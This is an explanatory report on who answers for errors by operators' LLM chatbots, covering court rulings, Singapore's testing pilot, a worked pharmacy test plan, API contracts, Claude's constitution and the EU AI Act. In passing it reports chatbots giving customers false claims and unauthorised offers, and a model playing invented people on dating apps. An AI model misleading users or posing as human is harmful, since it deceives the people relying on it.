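A small-claims tribunal decided the Air Canada case, and the airline had offered it little evidence. In May 2026 a much higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result on a fuller record. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic clinic whose two directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The clinic's chatbot, in reply to three questions in April 2025, had described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither director had a specialist qualification, and the last two specialist titles do not exist.

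The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own web texts, which made no false claim about the directors. The court still held the clinic responsible because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit its answers. The clinic had shown that it could do so after the association's warning letter, when it added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor.

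In the Canadian case, Moffatt had to prove carelessness and a loss, whereas the German association had to show only a misleading statement that could influence a customer's choice. A consumer group can therefore act on the answers to a few test questions before anyone is harmed. The clinic had to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter, and it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the judgment was not final as of June and that the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

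DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the two cases, which both concern operators, as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. A Chinese court ruled differently in a case involving a company that offered its own chatbot to the public. The chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered him money if it was mistaken, but the court did not hold the company liable (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*).

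Some operators pay for a chatbot's error without a ruling. In 2026 a Canadian BMW dealership honoured its chatbot's offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's car after CBC News called. According to The Drive, the sales manager said that, after an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had mistaken the amount the customer owed for the amount the dealership would pay. The model's developer could not have recognised that error from the conversation alone, because the offer looked like an ordinary price.

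The German and Canadian rulings put responsibility on the party with the best records, but neither requires an operator to count its errors, and together they give it reasons both for and against doing so. An operator that samples its chatbot's answers can fix a false one before a customer or a consumer group finds it. But sampling also creates a written record that the operator knew about the error, which would help a future claimant like Moffatt prove carelessness if the operator was slow to act.

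## How operators test their products, and what Singapore's assurance pilot found

An operator can look for errors before its product reaches customers, and can hire an outside firm to help. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how this works in practice. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built products on language models with 16 firms that specialise in testing such products.

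### What the 17 operators tested

The products included an airport's chatbot, a bank's email writer and a tool for screening job candidates. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 16 of the 17 were live, seven of them only in beta or with selected users. Twelve served the operators' own staff, and three used a model to direct an agent. Five were made to be installed at other companies, whose documents and settings might differ from those in the test.

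The rules required an outside firm to test the whole product, not only the model underneath. Each operator chose which risks to examine. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were a priority for at least 15 of the 17, well ahead of harmful content. The operators' other concerns depended on the product. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered, and a company serving Malaysian utilities worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

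Public benchmarks were of little use for questions about an operator's own documents, so only five of the tests used them. Testers more often simulated unusual situations or wrote questions for the product. Most used a language model to grade the answers and usually had human experts check some of the grades.

Finding suitable test questions was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality rules kept some testers from seeing system prompts or even using the product. Some products gave different answers to the same question, which made results hard to repeat. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work, and most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

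The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from this: test the risks that matter for the product, expect to create your own test data, check the steps inside the product as well as its final answer, and take care when using models as graders. These recommendations are sensible, but they only cover method. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how 17 operators tested their products but not how often those products failed.

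### A hospital's test of its report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built a tool that uses a fine-tuned Claude model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue removed during them. The tool extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps, then applies US guidelines to recommend when the patient should be examined again. The hospital hoped eventually to use the tool without having a person verify every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust.

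The hospital gave SoftServe, a consulting firm, about 100 anonymised old reports for which medical experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendation. It also changed its prompt so that the tool listed eight key facts in a format that software could read. As the AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes in its case study, SoftServe's scripts then checked four things:

- whether the tool's facts matched the experts' facts
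- whether its recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
- whether its facts contradicted one another, for example by giving a size for a polyp after counting none
- whether its recommendation followed from its own facts under the guidelines, which SoftServe had turned into code.

Sometimes the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong, which can happen when several findings each lead to the same advice. If either a large polyp or a high number of polyps justifies an early return, the tool can miss one of them in a patient who has both and still name the right date. The same mistake would produce the wrong date for a patient who had only the missed finding. Testing only the final answers would not have caught the error in the first patient's summary.

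The scripts also had faults, because SoftServe had not written rules for some unusual cases. The whole exercise took about 30 hours, and its results are confidential. Even if the tool had made no mistakes, 100 reports would only have shown, by the rule of three, that its error rate was below about 3%. According to the case study, 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports, and a future test could use 1,000. That would lower the bound to 0.3%, but the hospital already struggled to get enough of its experts' time.

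### The starter kits and the sandbox

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026). The kit covers inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It tells operators to set a pass mark before testing so that they cannot quietly lower it afterwards. For severe harms that the operator knows about, such as illegal content, it allows no failures.

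It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for riskier products. These sizes are reasonable for finding common faults, but a perfect score only rules out failure rates above about 6% with 50 prompts, or about 1.5% with 200.

The kit also repeats a mistake from a guest article in the pilot's report. Both say that about 10,000 prompts give a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 0.01%. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, an operator would have only about a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

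In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, but they don't give the product regulatory approval, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. One of the 13, a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital can ask about treatments and doses, resembles the pharmacy's assistant.

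On October 14, 2026, IMDA released a second kit, for agents. It checks which tools an agent used, what information the agent accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The same day, IMDA named the first five accredited testing firms. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific skills (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). Accreditation should help an operator find a competent tester, but competent testers may still measure different things.

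### A test plan for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to show that its assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to customers. It first has to define a failure. The definition used so far, a reply that omits a relevant leaflet warning, doesn't settle whether "check with your pharmacist" counts as a warning. Two pharmacists could independently label the same 100 replies and rewrite the definition wherever they disagree. They should count refusals separately, because an assistant that refused every question would be safe but useless.

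They also need to know which medicines the customer actually takes. If they judge a reply from the record the assistant saw, they will approve the bad answer about ibuprofen, because the diuretic is missing from that record. For at least some cases, someone will have to phone the customer and ask.

Before the app launches, the chain can pick at random from questions that people asked by phone, at the counter and in its website's search box, and pair them with the customers' records, with names removed. Pharmacists should also invent difficult questions and report those results separately, because a test full of rare drug combinations is good for finding faults but would greatly exaggerate how often customers encounter them.

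The test should use the product as customers will get it, with its fine-tuned model, system prompt, leaflet search and record lookup. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a post from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, also warns against relying on the model's benchmark results. Saving the intermediate steps, as the hospital did, would show whether a bad reply came from finding the wrong leaflet or misreading the right one.

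The table gives the number of randomly chosen replies needed to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, rounded up to the next 50.

| Failures found | Replies needed if the checkers catch every failure | Replies needed if the grader misses a fifth of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5,950 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,900 |

The chain has to choose the sample size in advance. If it added more replies each time it found a failure, the 95% figure would no longer be accurate. The assistant in the earlier examples, which fails in 0.2% of its replies, would produce about six failures in 3,000 replies and would not pass. A much better assistant, with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, could also miss the target by chance, because a sample of 3,000 would contain no failures only about 22% of the time. A chain with a good product therefore has reason to plan for a larger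 sample.

### Checking the grader

The pharmacists would need 150 hours to read 3,000 replies at three minutes each, which is longer than many of the pilot's entire projects took. An automatic grader could read all the replies and pass only the suspicious ones to a pharmacist. But if the grader misses a fifth of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8 × n). After 3,000 replies without a confirmed failure, the chain could then claim a rate below 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 1,000. The right-hand column gives the larger samples it would need to make up for the misses.

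To find out how many failures the grader misses, the chain needs replies that it already knows are bad. Pharmacists could make 100 by deleting the necessary warnings from good replies. Comparing the grader with pharmacists on a random sample would not show how many failures it misses, because when 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect human checker 99.9% of the time.

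If the grader caught 80 of those 100, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 71%. Allowing for that uncertainty, the chain would need about 5,200 replies without a confirmed failure. Even that may be too few, because a neatly deleted warning could be easier to notice than a natural mistake. The chain should add any bad replies that it finds later to the collection.

False alarms are a smaller problem. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the good replies in a sample of 5,200, pharmacists would have to read about 50 extra replies.

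### From a limited launch to regular audits

Phone questions may differ from what people type into an app, so the chain still has to test the assistant with real users. It could start by having the assistant draft an answer to each question while a pharmacist writes the one the customer receives. The UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a similar arrangement for medical AI, in which the software ran alongside doctors but its outputs did not affect decisions about patients.

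The chain could then open the assistant to 5% of its app users, chosen at random. If all users together would ask 50,000 questions a month, this group would ask about 2,500. Volunteers would be easier to recruit, but they might be younger and take fewer medicines than other customers.

After the full launch, pharmacists could check 250 randomly chosen conversations a month, or 3,000 a year. If they found no failures all year, and each month had about the same number of questions, the average failure rate would be below 1 in 1,000, even if it varied between months. If they found none in a single month, they could conclude only that the rate that month was below about 1.2%, so a serious fault lasting three weeks could go unnoticed. Customers' complaints and the grader's flags might reveal it sooner.

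None of these checks would detect an injury that appears weeks later in a hospital's records. The chain could phone some customers afterward, but kidney injuries have many causes, so it would be hard to connect one to a particular reply.

### When the developer changes the model

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the operator tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to models already in use. An operator's software requests a model by name, and some names always point to the developer's latest recommended version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A pharmacy could have tested the first release and, without changing its own software, ended up using a model it had never tested.

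An operator can usually protect itself by requesting a fixed version, but only five of the nine developers documented how to do this. Only two flagged safety-related changes in their release notes. Even with a fixed version, components around the model can still change, such as content filters or the software that directs requests. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. The host Replicate comes closest, because it labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so the code changes if the contents do.

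The study measured disclosure, so it does not show how often developers make unannounced changes or how much harm those changes cause. But extremist content rose 18-fold after one OpenAI model replaced another, which shows that a new version can greatly change how often a rare failure occurs.

Developers also retire old versions, so the pharmacy can't keep using one indefinitely. While both versions are available, it could ask them the same few thousand questions and have pharmacists read the pairs of replies in which the warnings differ. It could also repeat a fixed set of 300 questions every week to detect unannounced changes. If the old version had answered all 300 correctly and the new one failed 1% of the time, the pharmacy would have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure in the first week. With a failure rate of 0.2%, the chance would be only 45%.

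### Combining the results of many operators

Suppose fifty pharmacy chains each check 60 random replies and none finds a failure. Alone, each chain can only exclude failure rates above about 5%. By pooling their 3,000 replies, they can exclude an average rate above 1 in 1,000, counting each chain equally, though any one chain could still have a rate of a few per cent.

Combined results would also help them notice a change in the model. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a chain that checked 60 replies a month would expect to find less than one failure a month both before and after it. The fifty chains together would expect their monthly count to rise from 3 to 30. If each chain recorded the date and model version, they could see whether the rise began with the update.

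The results from Singapore's sandbox can't be combined like this. The products do different jobs, and the organisers did not collect the pilot's results. Not collecting them probably made it easier to recruit participants. Three of the pilot's 17 operators do not appear by name in its list of products, and the drug company MSD did not disclose what its product does. An operator that publishes a failure rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, and may help people who want to sue it. Testing firms also did not want to reveal too much about their methods.

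There also appears to be no public survey of how many operators test their products. The pilot cannot be used to estimate that number because its participants volunteered, and operators that test nothing are unlikely to volunteer. Operators' own claims about their testing are not much help either, as New York's one-page test summary showed.

Operators willing to share results would have to agree on what to count. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants in the pilot asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result for the same system. Existing measures are not precise enough for that. For example, the common measure "faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support an answer or only that they do not contradict it. The bad reply "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food" could pass both versions if the leaflet recommends taking the tablets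 with food. IMDA lists comparing results across applications as future work.

The fifty chains would need the same definition of a failure, the same unit, random samples, and a measured miss rate for each grader. They could test whether their pharmacists grade alike by having every chain's pharmacists label the same 200 replies. If one chain's pharmacists found 12 failures and another's found 6, the first chain could report twice the failure rate of the second even if their assistants were equally good.

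## What API contracts and usage policies require of operators

The fifty pharmacy chains could agree to count failures the same way, but someone would have to make them do it. A developer is well placed to try, because every operator accepts a contract and a usage policy before using its API. These documents give operators many duties, but neither Anthropic's contract nor its policy requires an operator to measure how often its product fails or to send Anthropic the figure.

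Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is the contract for API customers, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, sets out what they may do with Claude. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, supplement a longer Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents, the current Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's current Commercial Terms took effect on June 17, 2025.

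### Prohibited uses

Anthropic's list of prohibitions describes some of the misuse the company found in 2026 almost word for word. The sham pharmacy would break the rule against distributing counterfeit goods, and the dating apps broke the rule against bots that claim to be human. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already banned networks of fake accounts and news sites, but had scattered the rules across several sections and has now put them in one.

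The policy also covers operators that use Claude through a cloud host, although Anthropic may not see what they do with it. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud, the company learned how much each customer used the model but did not receive prompts or answers. It could therefore calculate what share of its traffic passed unseen through Google's cloud, but it could not read the text to check for forbidden uses.

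Anthropic's new policy lets it suspend customers when it only suspects a violation, so it can act on incomplete evidence. The September 2025 version reserved that right for cases where Anthropic had learned of a violation, according to the comparison in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new policy also adds milder responses, such as a warning.

### When a pharmacist has to read the reply

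Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has stricter rules for eleven "High-risk Areas", including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the power to change Claude's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The operator must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. An August 2025 update limited such rules to outputs that consumers see, but the current rules also cover a landlord who uses Claude to rank rental applications, even if applicants never see the ranking.

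The medical area includes recommending a medicine to an individual. If Claude looks up a customer's prescriptions and then writes "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food", that almost certainly counts. A pharmacist therefore has to read the reply before the customer does. The assistant described so far answers customers directly, so it would break the policy.

If all 50,000 monthly questions required personal advice and each review took three minutes, the chain would need 2,500 hours of pharmacists' time a month, or about 16 full-time pharmacists. It would need about three pharmacists if only a fifth of the questions required personal advice.

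The chain could avoid this cost by removing the prescription lookup. The rule exempts general information unless the operator applies it to the individual's circumstances, so an assistant that only explains the ibuprofen leaflet needs no reviewer. But that assistant would have no access to the customer's blood pressure prescription, and she would have to notice for herself that the leaflet's warning applied to her. The rule is sensible for each product separately, but it makes the product with less information about the customer much cheaper to run.

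Review would also produce most of a failure count as a by-product. If the pharmacists recorded each correction, the chain would have a minimum failure rate for the drafts, and a random check of approved replies would help it estimate how many failures they had missed. Anthropic requires the review but does not require the pharmacists to record their corrections.

The other companies have similar rules about human involvement. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and its Service terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT to healthcare organisations, whose staff must verify its output and not rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024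 bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare unless a human supervises them.

### Who pays when an answer causes harm

The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's Services Agreement from May 2025 because the two companies divided the risk differently. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement. The OpenAI entry on copyright and similar claims instead reflects the Service terms of November 2026.

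| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | The customer must judge whether they suit its product | The customer is solely responsible for their use and for checking accuracy |
| Warranty | None for accuracy | None for accuracy, but the service had to match its documentation |
| Claims the developer will defend | Copyright and other intellectual property | Copyright and other intellectual property |
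| Claims the customer must defend | Those about its inputs or data, or about breaches of policy | Those about its own application or content, or about breaches of the agreement |
| Limit on most other liability | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees paid in the past 12 months |

An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against a claim and pay the resulting damages. Both developers make exceptions to their indemnities when a customer combines the model's output with other technology, as most operators' products do.

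Suppose the customer with the sore back injures her kidneys and sues both the pharmacy and Anthropic. She never signed the contract, so its limits do not bind her. But the pharmacy promised to defend Anthropic against claims related to data the pharmacy supplied, including the prescription record that lacked the diuretic, so Anthropic could argue that the pharmacy must pay for both of them. The 12-month limit would not protect the pharmacy, because it does not apply to indemnities. If the diuretic was in the record and Claude ignored it, the pharmacy could sue Anthropic, but it could recover at most a year's fees, and Anthropic never promised accurate answers.

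Anthropic also requires the pharmacy to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The warning may protect Anthropic more than it protects the pharmacy. The Canadian tribunal saw no reason why an airline's customer should check one part of the airline's website against another, and a pharmacy's customer has even more reason to expect that the pharmacy has checked its own advice.

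### Testing, reporting and audits

Under Anthropic's terms, the pharmacy has to evaluate whether outputs are appropriate for its use, including where a human should review them. This effectively requires some testing, but Anthropic sets no sample size, pass mark or schedule, so a pharmacist who tried twenty questions and found the answers acceptable might have complied. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, introduced in 2023, is more explicit. It requires customers who use AWS's AI services for consequential decisions, including medical advice, to assess the risks and put suitable testing and human oversight in place, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough either.

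The pharmacy must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised its account, but it does not have to tell Anthropic if it finds 100 bad replies. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate or harmful outputs by email or with a feedback button, but does not require it. As with New York's feedback votes, nobody would know from these reports how many failures went unreported.

The Commercial Terms do not give Anthropic a right to audit the pharmacy's records, but the pharmacy must cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the Usage Policy. Anthropic could presumably use this requirement to ask whether a pharmacist reviews personal advice. Demanding a failure rate would be harder, since an honest mistake that a pharmacist missed breaks no rule. In the other direction, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to give customers an independent auditor's report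 on its security controls once a year if they asked. The report did not cover the accuracy of answers.

For a pharmacy that uses Claude through Anthropic's API, the duties come out like this:

| Task | Who has to do it |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the answers suit the product | Pharmacy |
| Have a pharmacist review personal medical advice | Pharmacy |
| Tell customers that they are dealing with AI and should check its facts | Pharmacy |
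| Keep agents within the Usage Policy | Pharmacy |
| Report a compromised account | Pharmacy |
| Watch for breaches of the Usage Policy | Anthropic, where it can see the traffic |
| Defend the pharmacy against copyright claims | Anthropic, with exceptions |
| Report wrong answers to Anthropic | Nobody |
| Measure the failure rate | Nobody |
| Warn the pharmacy about failures at other operators | Nobody |

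Neither the Commercial Terms nor the Usage Policy assigns the task to anyone. A large customer may have negotiated different terms, and laws may add other duties.

### Claude's own treatment of operators

A contract works only if the operator obeys it or someone notices a breach. Anthropic also tries to build some protection into the model. It trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, under which Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee would treat those of a relatively trusted manager. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should require more justification for instructions that could do more harm.

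Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to act against those users. Claude should accept a pharmacy's instruction to discuss only medicines without asking why, but if a sham pharmacy told it to assure customers that counterfeit pills were genuine, it should refuse. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users when it cannot help so that they can look elsewhere, point them to emergency services if a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

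This protection applies wherever the model is deployed, including on Bedrock and under zero data retention, where Anthropic's staff cannot read any of the text. It costs small operators nothing.

However, Claude can only act on what it is shown. It cannot warn about a diuretic that is missing from the record, and it usually cannot verify that a "pharmacy" is one. Claude played the dating studio's invented people in April 2026, three months after Anthropic published the constitution, though the studio may have been using a model trained before its publication. Training also does not guarantee behaviour, and an operator's fine-tuning might weaken its effects.

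A model can behave well without anyone measuring how often it fails. Claude might refuse a sham pharmacy's requests 500 times on Bedrock without Anthropic learning of a single refusal. There is also some risk that each party relies on the others' safeguards. Claude's constitution says that Claude is not the only safeguard, because Anthropic and operators have their own. A small operator may assume that a carefully trained model needs little checking.

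### The argument for making operators responsible

The contracts place most duties on operators. A reasonable argument for this is that operators know what the product is for, control it, and can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and many lawyers think that party should be liable.

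The claim about knowledge is mostly right. The pharmacy knows that its customers are often old and take several medicines, and its pharmacists can recognise a bad answer. But it may not know what another pharmacy dispensed, or that the developer has replaced the model without changing its name.

Control is more evenly divided. The pharmacy writes the system prompt, chooses the leaflets and decides whether to launch. The German court held the cosmetic clinic responsible on similar grounds. But the pharmacy cannot change how Anthropic trained Claude or keep an old version after Anthropic retires it. In the PocketOS case, the database host could have made the deletion reversible by adding a delay, which it later did.

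Whether operators can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the cause. Suppose a chain's search returns the wrong leaflet. The chain might fix it for $2,000, while a developer would first have to learn how the chain's system works. Now suppose the model tends to drop warnings when a prompt is long. If 500 operators each spend $2,000 to find and work around the fault, they spend $1 million in total, when the developer might have fixed it once for $200,000. These prices are invented, but a fault that many products share will often be cheaper to fix at its source. Such a fault may also be too rare for any single operator to notice, even if pooled counts would reveal it.

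The argument for having operators measure failures is therefore stronger than the argument for having them prevent failures. An operator already has the records to count failures in its own product more easily than anyone else can, even if someone else fixes them. Yet the contracts hold operators responsible for the consequences of failures without requiring them to count those failures.

### Objections from small operators

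Bargaining power is very unequal. When large banks objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, the company redesigned its system. Its Usage Policy also allows it to tailor restrictions for some government customers. A single-branch pharmacy accepts the standard terms, which Anthropic can change with 30 days' notice. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the drafter.

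Some operators also lack the skill to check replies, and small operators must check a larger share of them. Checking 3,000 replies takes 150 hours, whether they come from a pharmacy chain that answers 50,000 questions a month or a small pharmacy that answers 500, but that sample is 0.5% of the chain's yearly replies and half of the small pharmacy's. A business that lacks the resources to check medical advice probably should not give it automatically. That argument is less convincing for a florist's chatbot, and even the pharmacy could reasonably expect the company that sold it the model to provide a test set and a grader.

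Operators also cannot inspect the model, and Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering. The pharmacy can still count wrong answers by comparing replies with leaflets, but it would need to look inside to learn why the model drops a warning. The Usage Policy also bans deliberately getting around Claude's safeguards without Anthropic's authorisation, so the pharmacy should probably ask before following Singapore's advice to try adversarial prompts on its own assistant.

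The objection that an operator sees only its own data is the hardest to answer, because more effort by the operator will not help. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe AI products as the joint work of companies connected by flows of data. Each company can see only so far up or down the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A contract that makes the pharmacy responsible for outputs does not let it see how Anthropic trained the model or whether a competitor's deployment failed in the same way.

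Passing information along the chain may help less than hoped, because *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations of a model's decisions can become misleading as they pass from one company to the next. It also found that a base model's design affects products fine-tuned from it. Raw counts with an agreed definition should be less prone to distortion than explanations. The pharmacy is free to share its own counts because, under Anthropic's terms, Claude's answers to its customers are the pharmacy's property and confidential information.

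### How cloud companies divide responsibility for security

Cloud companies faced a similar question years ago. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS secures the buildings, the machines and the software that separates one customer from another, and customers secure what they put there, including their data, passwords and access settings.

The division has held up even after large failures. In 2019 an intruder used a badly configured firewall to take data on about 106 million people from Capital One's systems on AWS. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million but did not fine AWS.

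Dividing responsibility for cloud storage between provider and customer works partly because each can check its own share. For example, software can detect whether a folder is open to the public. Responsibility for a missing medicine warning is not as clearly divided, because the omission may occur only with a particular combination of model, leaflet and system prompt. The developer and the pharmacy can then both show that their own part passed its tests.

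AWS customers kept leaving storage folders open to the public by mistake, and for years that was their responsibility. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new folders unless the customer deliberately allows it. Customers are still responsible for the setting, but the mistake is now much harder to make. A developer or host could do something similar by having its software pick, by default, 250 random conversations a month for the operator's own staff to check. The developer or host would not see the text.

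A contract could go further and require operators to report their failure counts to the developer. The developer would have to define failure for each kind of product, pool the results and warn operators about shared faults. It would also have to persuade customers to accept the requirement, and the dispute over storage showed how strongly they can object. If only Anthropic required this, operators could switch to another developer's model, and those with the worst products would have the most reason to leave. If they left, the average failure rate among the remaining operators would fall even if no product had improved.

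## How the EU AI Act divides duties between model providers and those who build on them

Unlike a developer's contract, a law still binds an operator that switches to another model. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some companies to monitor their AI products after launch and report serious harm. The company whose name is on the finished product must do most of this work, and it usually does not have to tell the model's developer what it finds.

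Much of the Act has yet to take effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, and gave businesses more time to meet the rules for "high-risk" systems. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons for changing the Act. High-risk duties now begin on two dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

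| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

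### The Act's names for the parties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions, which separate models from the systems that businesses build with them. A developer such as Anthropic is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, whether its own or another company's. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity.

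A pharmacy chain that builds its own medicine assistant is both a downstream provider and a deployer. If it buys a finished assistant from a software company, that company is the system's provider and the chain is only the deployer. A customer who asks the assistant about her sore back is neither a provider nor a deployer, because her use is personal.

The Act uses "operator" much more broadly than AI companies do. The term includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so it could describe both the pharmacy and Anthropic. The Act does not define cloud hosts. A host that only runs another company's model would probably count as a supplier to the system's provider, but a host that sold a finished assistant under its own brand would be the provider.

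### What developers already owe

Article 53 requires a developer to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its maximum input size and the origin of its training and testing data. The list does not include test results or failure rates. The developer must record its evaluation results in a separate file, but it has to show that file only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask.

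The pharmacy could still argue for more than the minimum, because Article 53 requires the documentation to give system providers a good understanding of the model's limitations. A known tendency to drop medicine warnings from long answers would seem to be such a limitation. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights and certain other details public, does not have to provide this documentation unless the model carries "systemic risk".

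Systemic risks are those that come from the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety or society. Under Article 55, the developers of such models must test them, including with adversarial prompts, and reduce these risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A kidney injury to one pharmacy customer could qualify. But Article 55 does not specify how a developer should learn of such an injury, and it does not require the pharmacy to report it to the developer.

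The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, developers should keep gathering information about their models after release, for example through user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They should also tell downstream providers and users how to report serious incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in such an incident, it has 10 days to report a death to the AI Office and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health.

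So the pharmacy may have a form to fill in, but the Code does not bind the pharmacy. The monitoring is also aimed at systemic risks. Every signatory of the chapter must assess four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could monitor all four conscientiously without counting how often medicine warnings are missing.

### Enforcement against developers

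Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, get access to their models to evaluate them, and require them to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

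The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its first tool of choice. It was already holding them before August, but it can now compel answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the other powers, and notes that a developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply.

An information request can only produce what the developer has, which excludes most conversations held under zero data retention. Access to the model would let the AI Office test the model but not the pharmacy's whole product.

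### Incident laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois also have laws that require large developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

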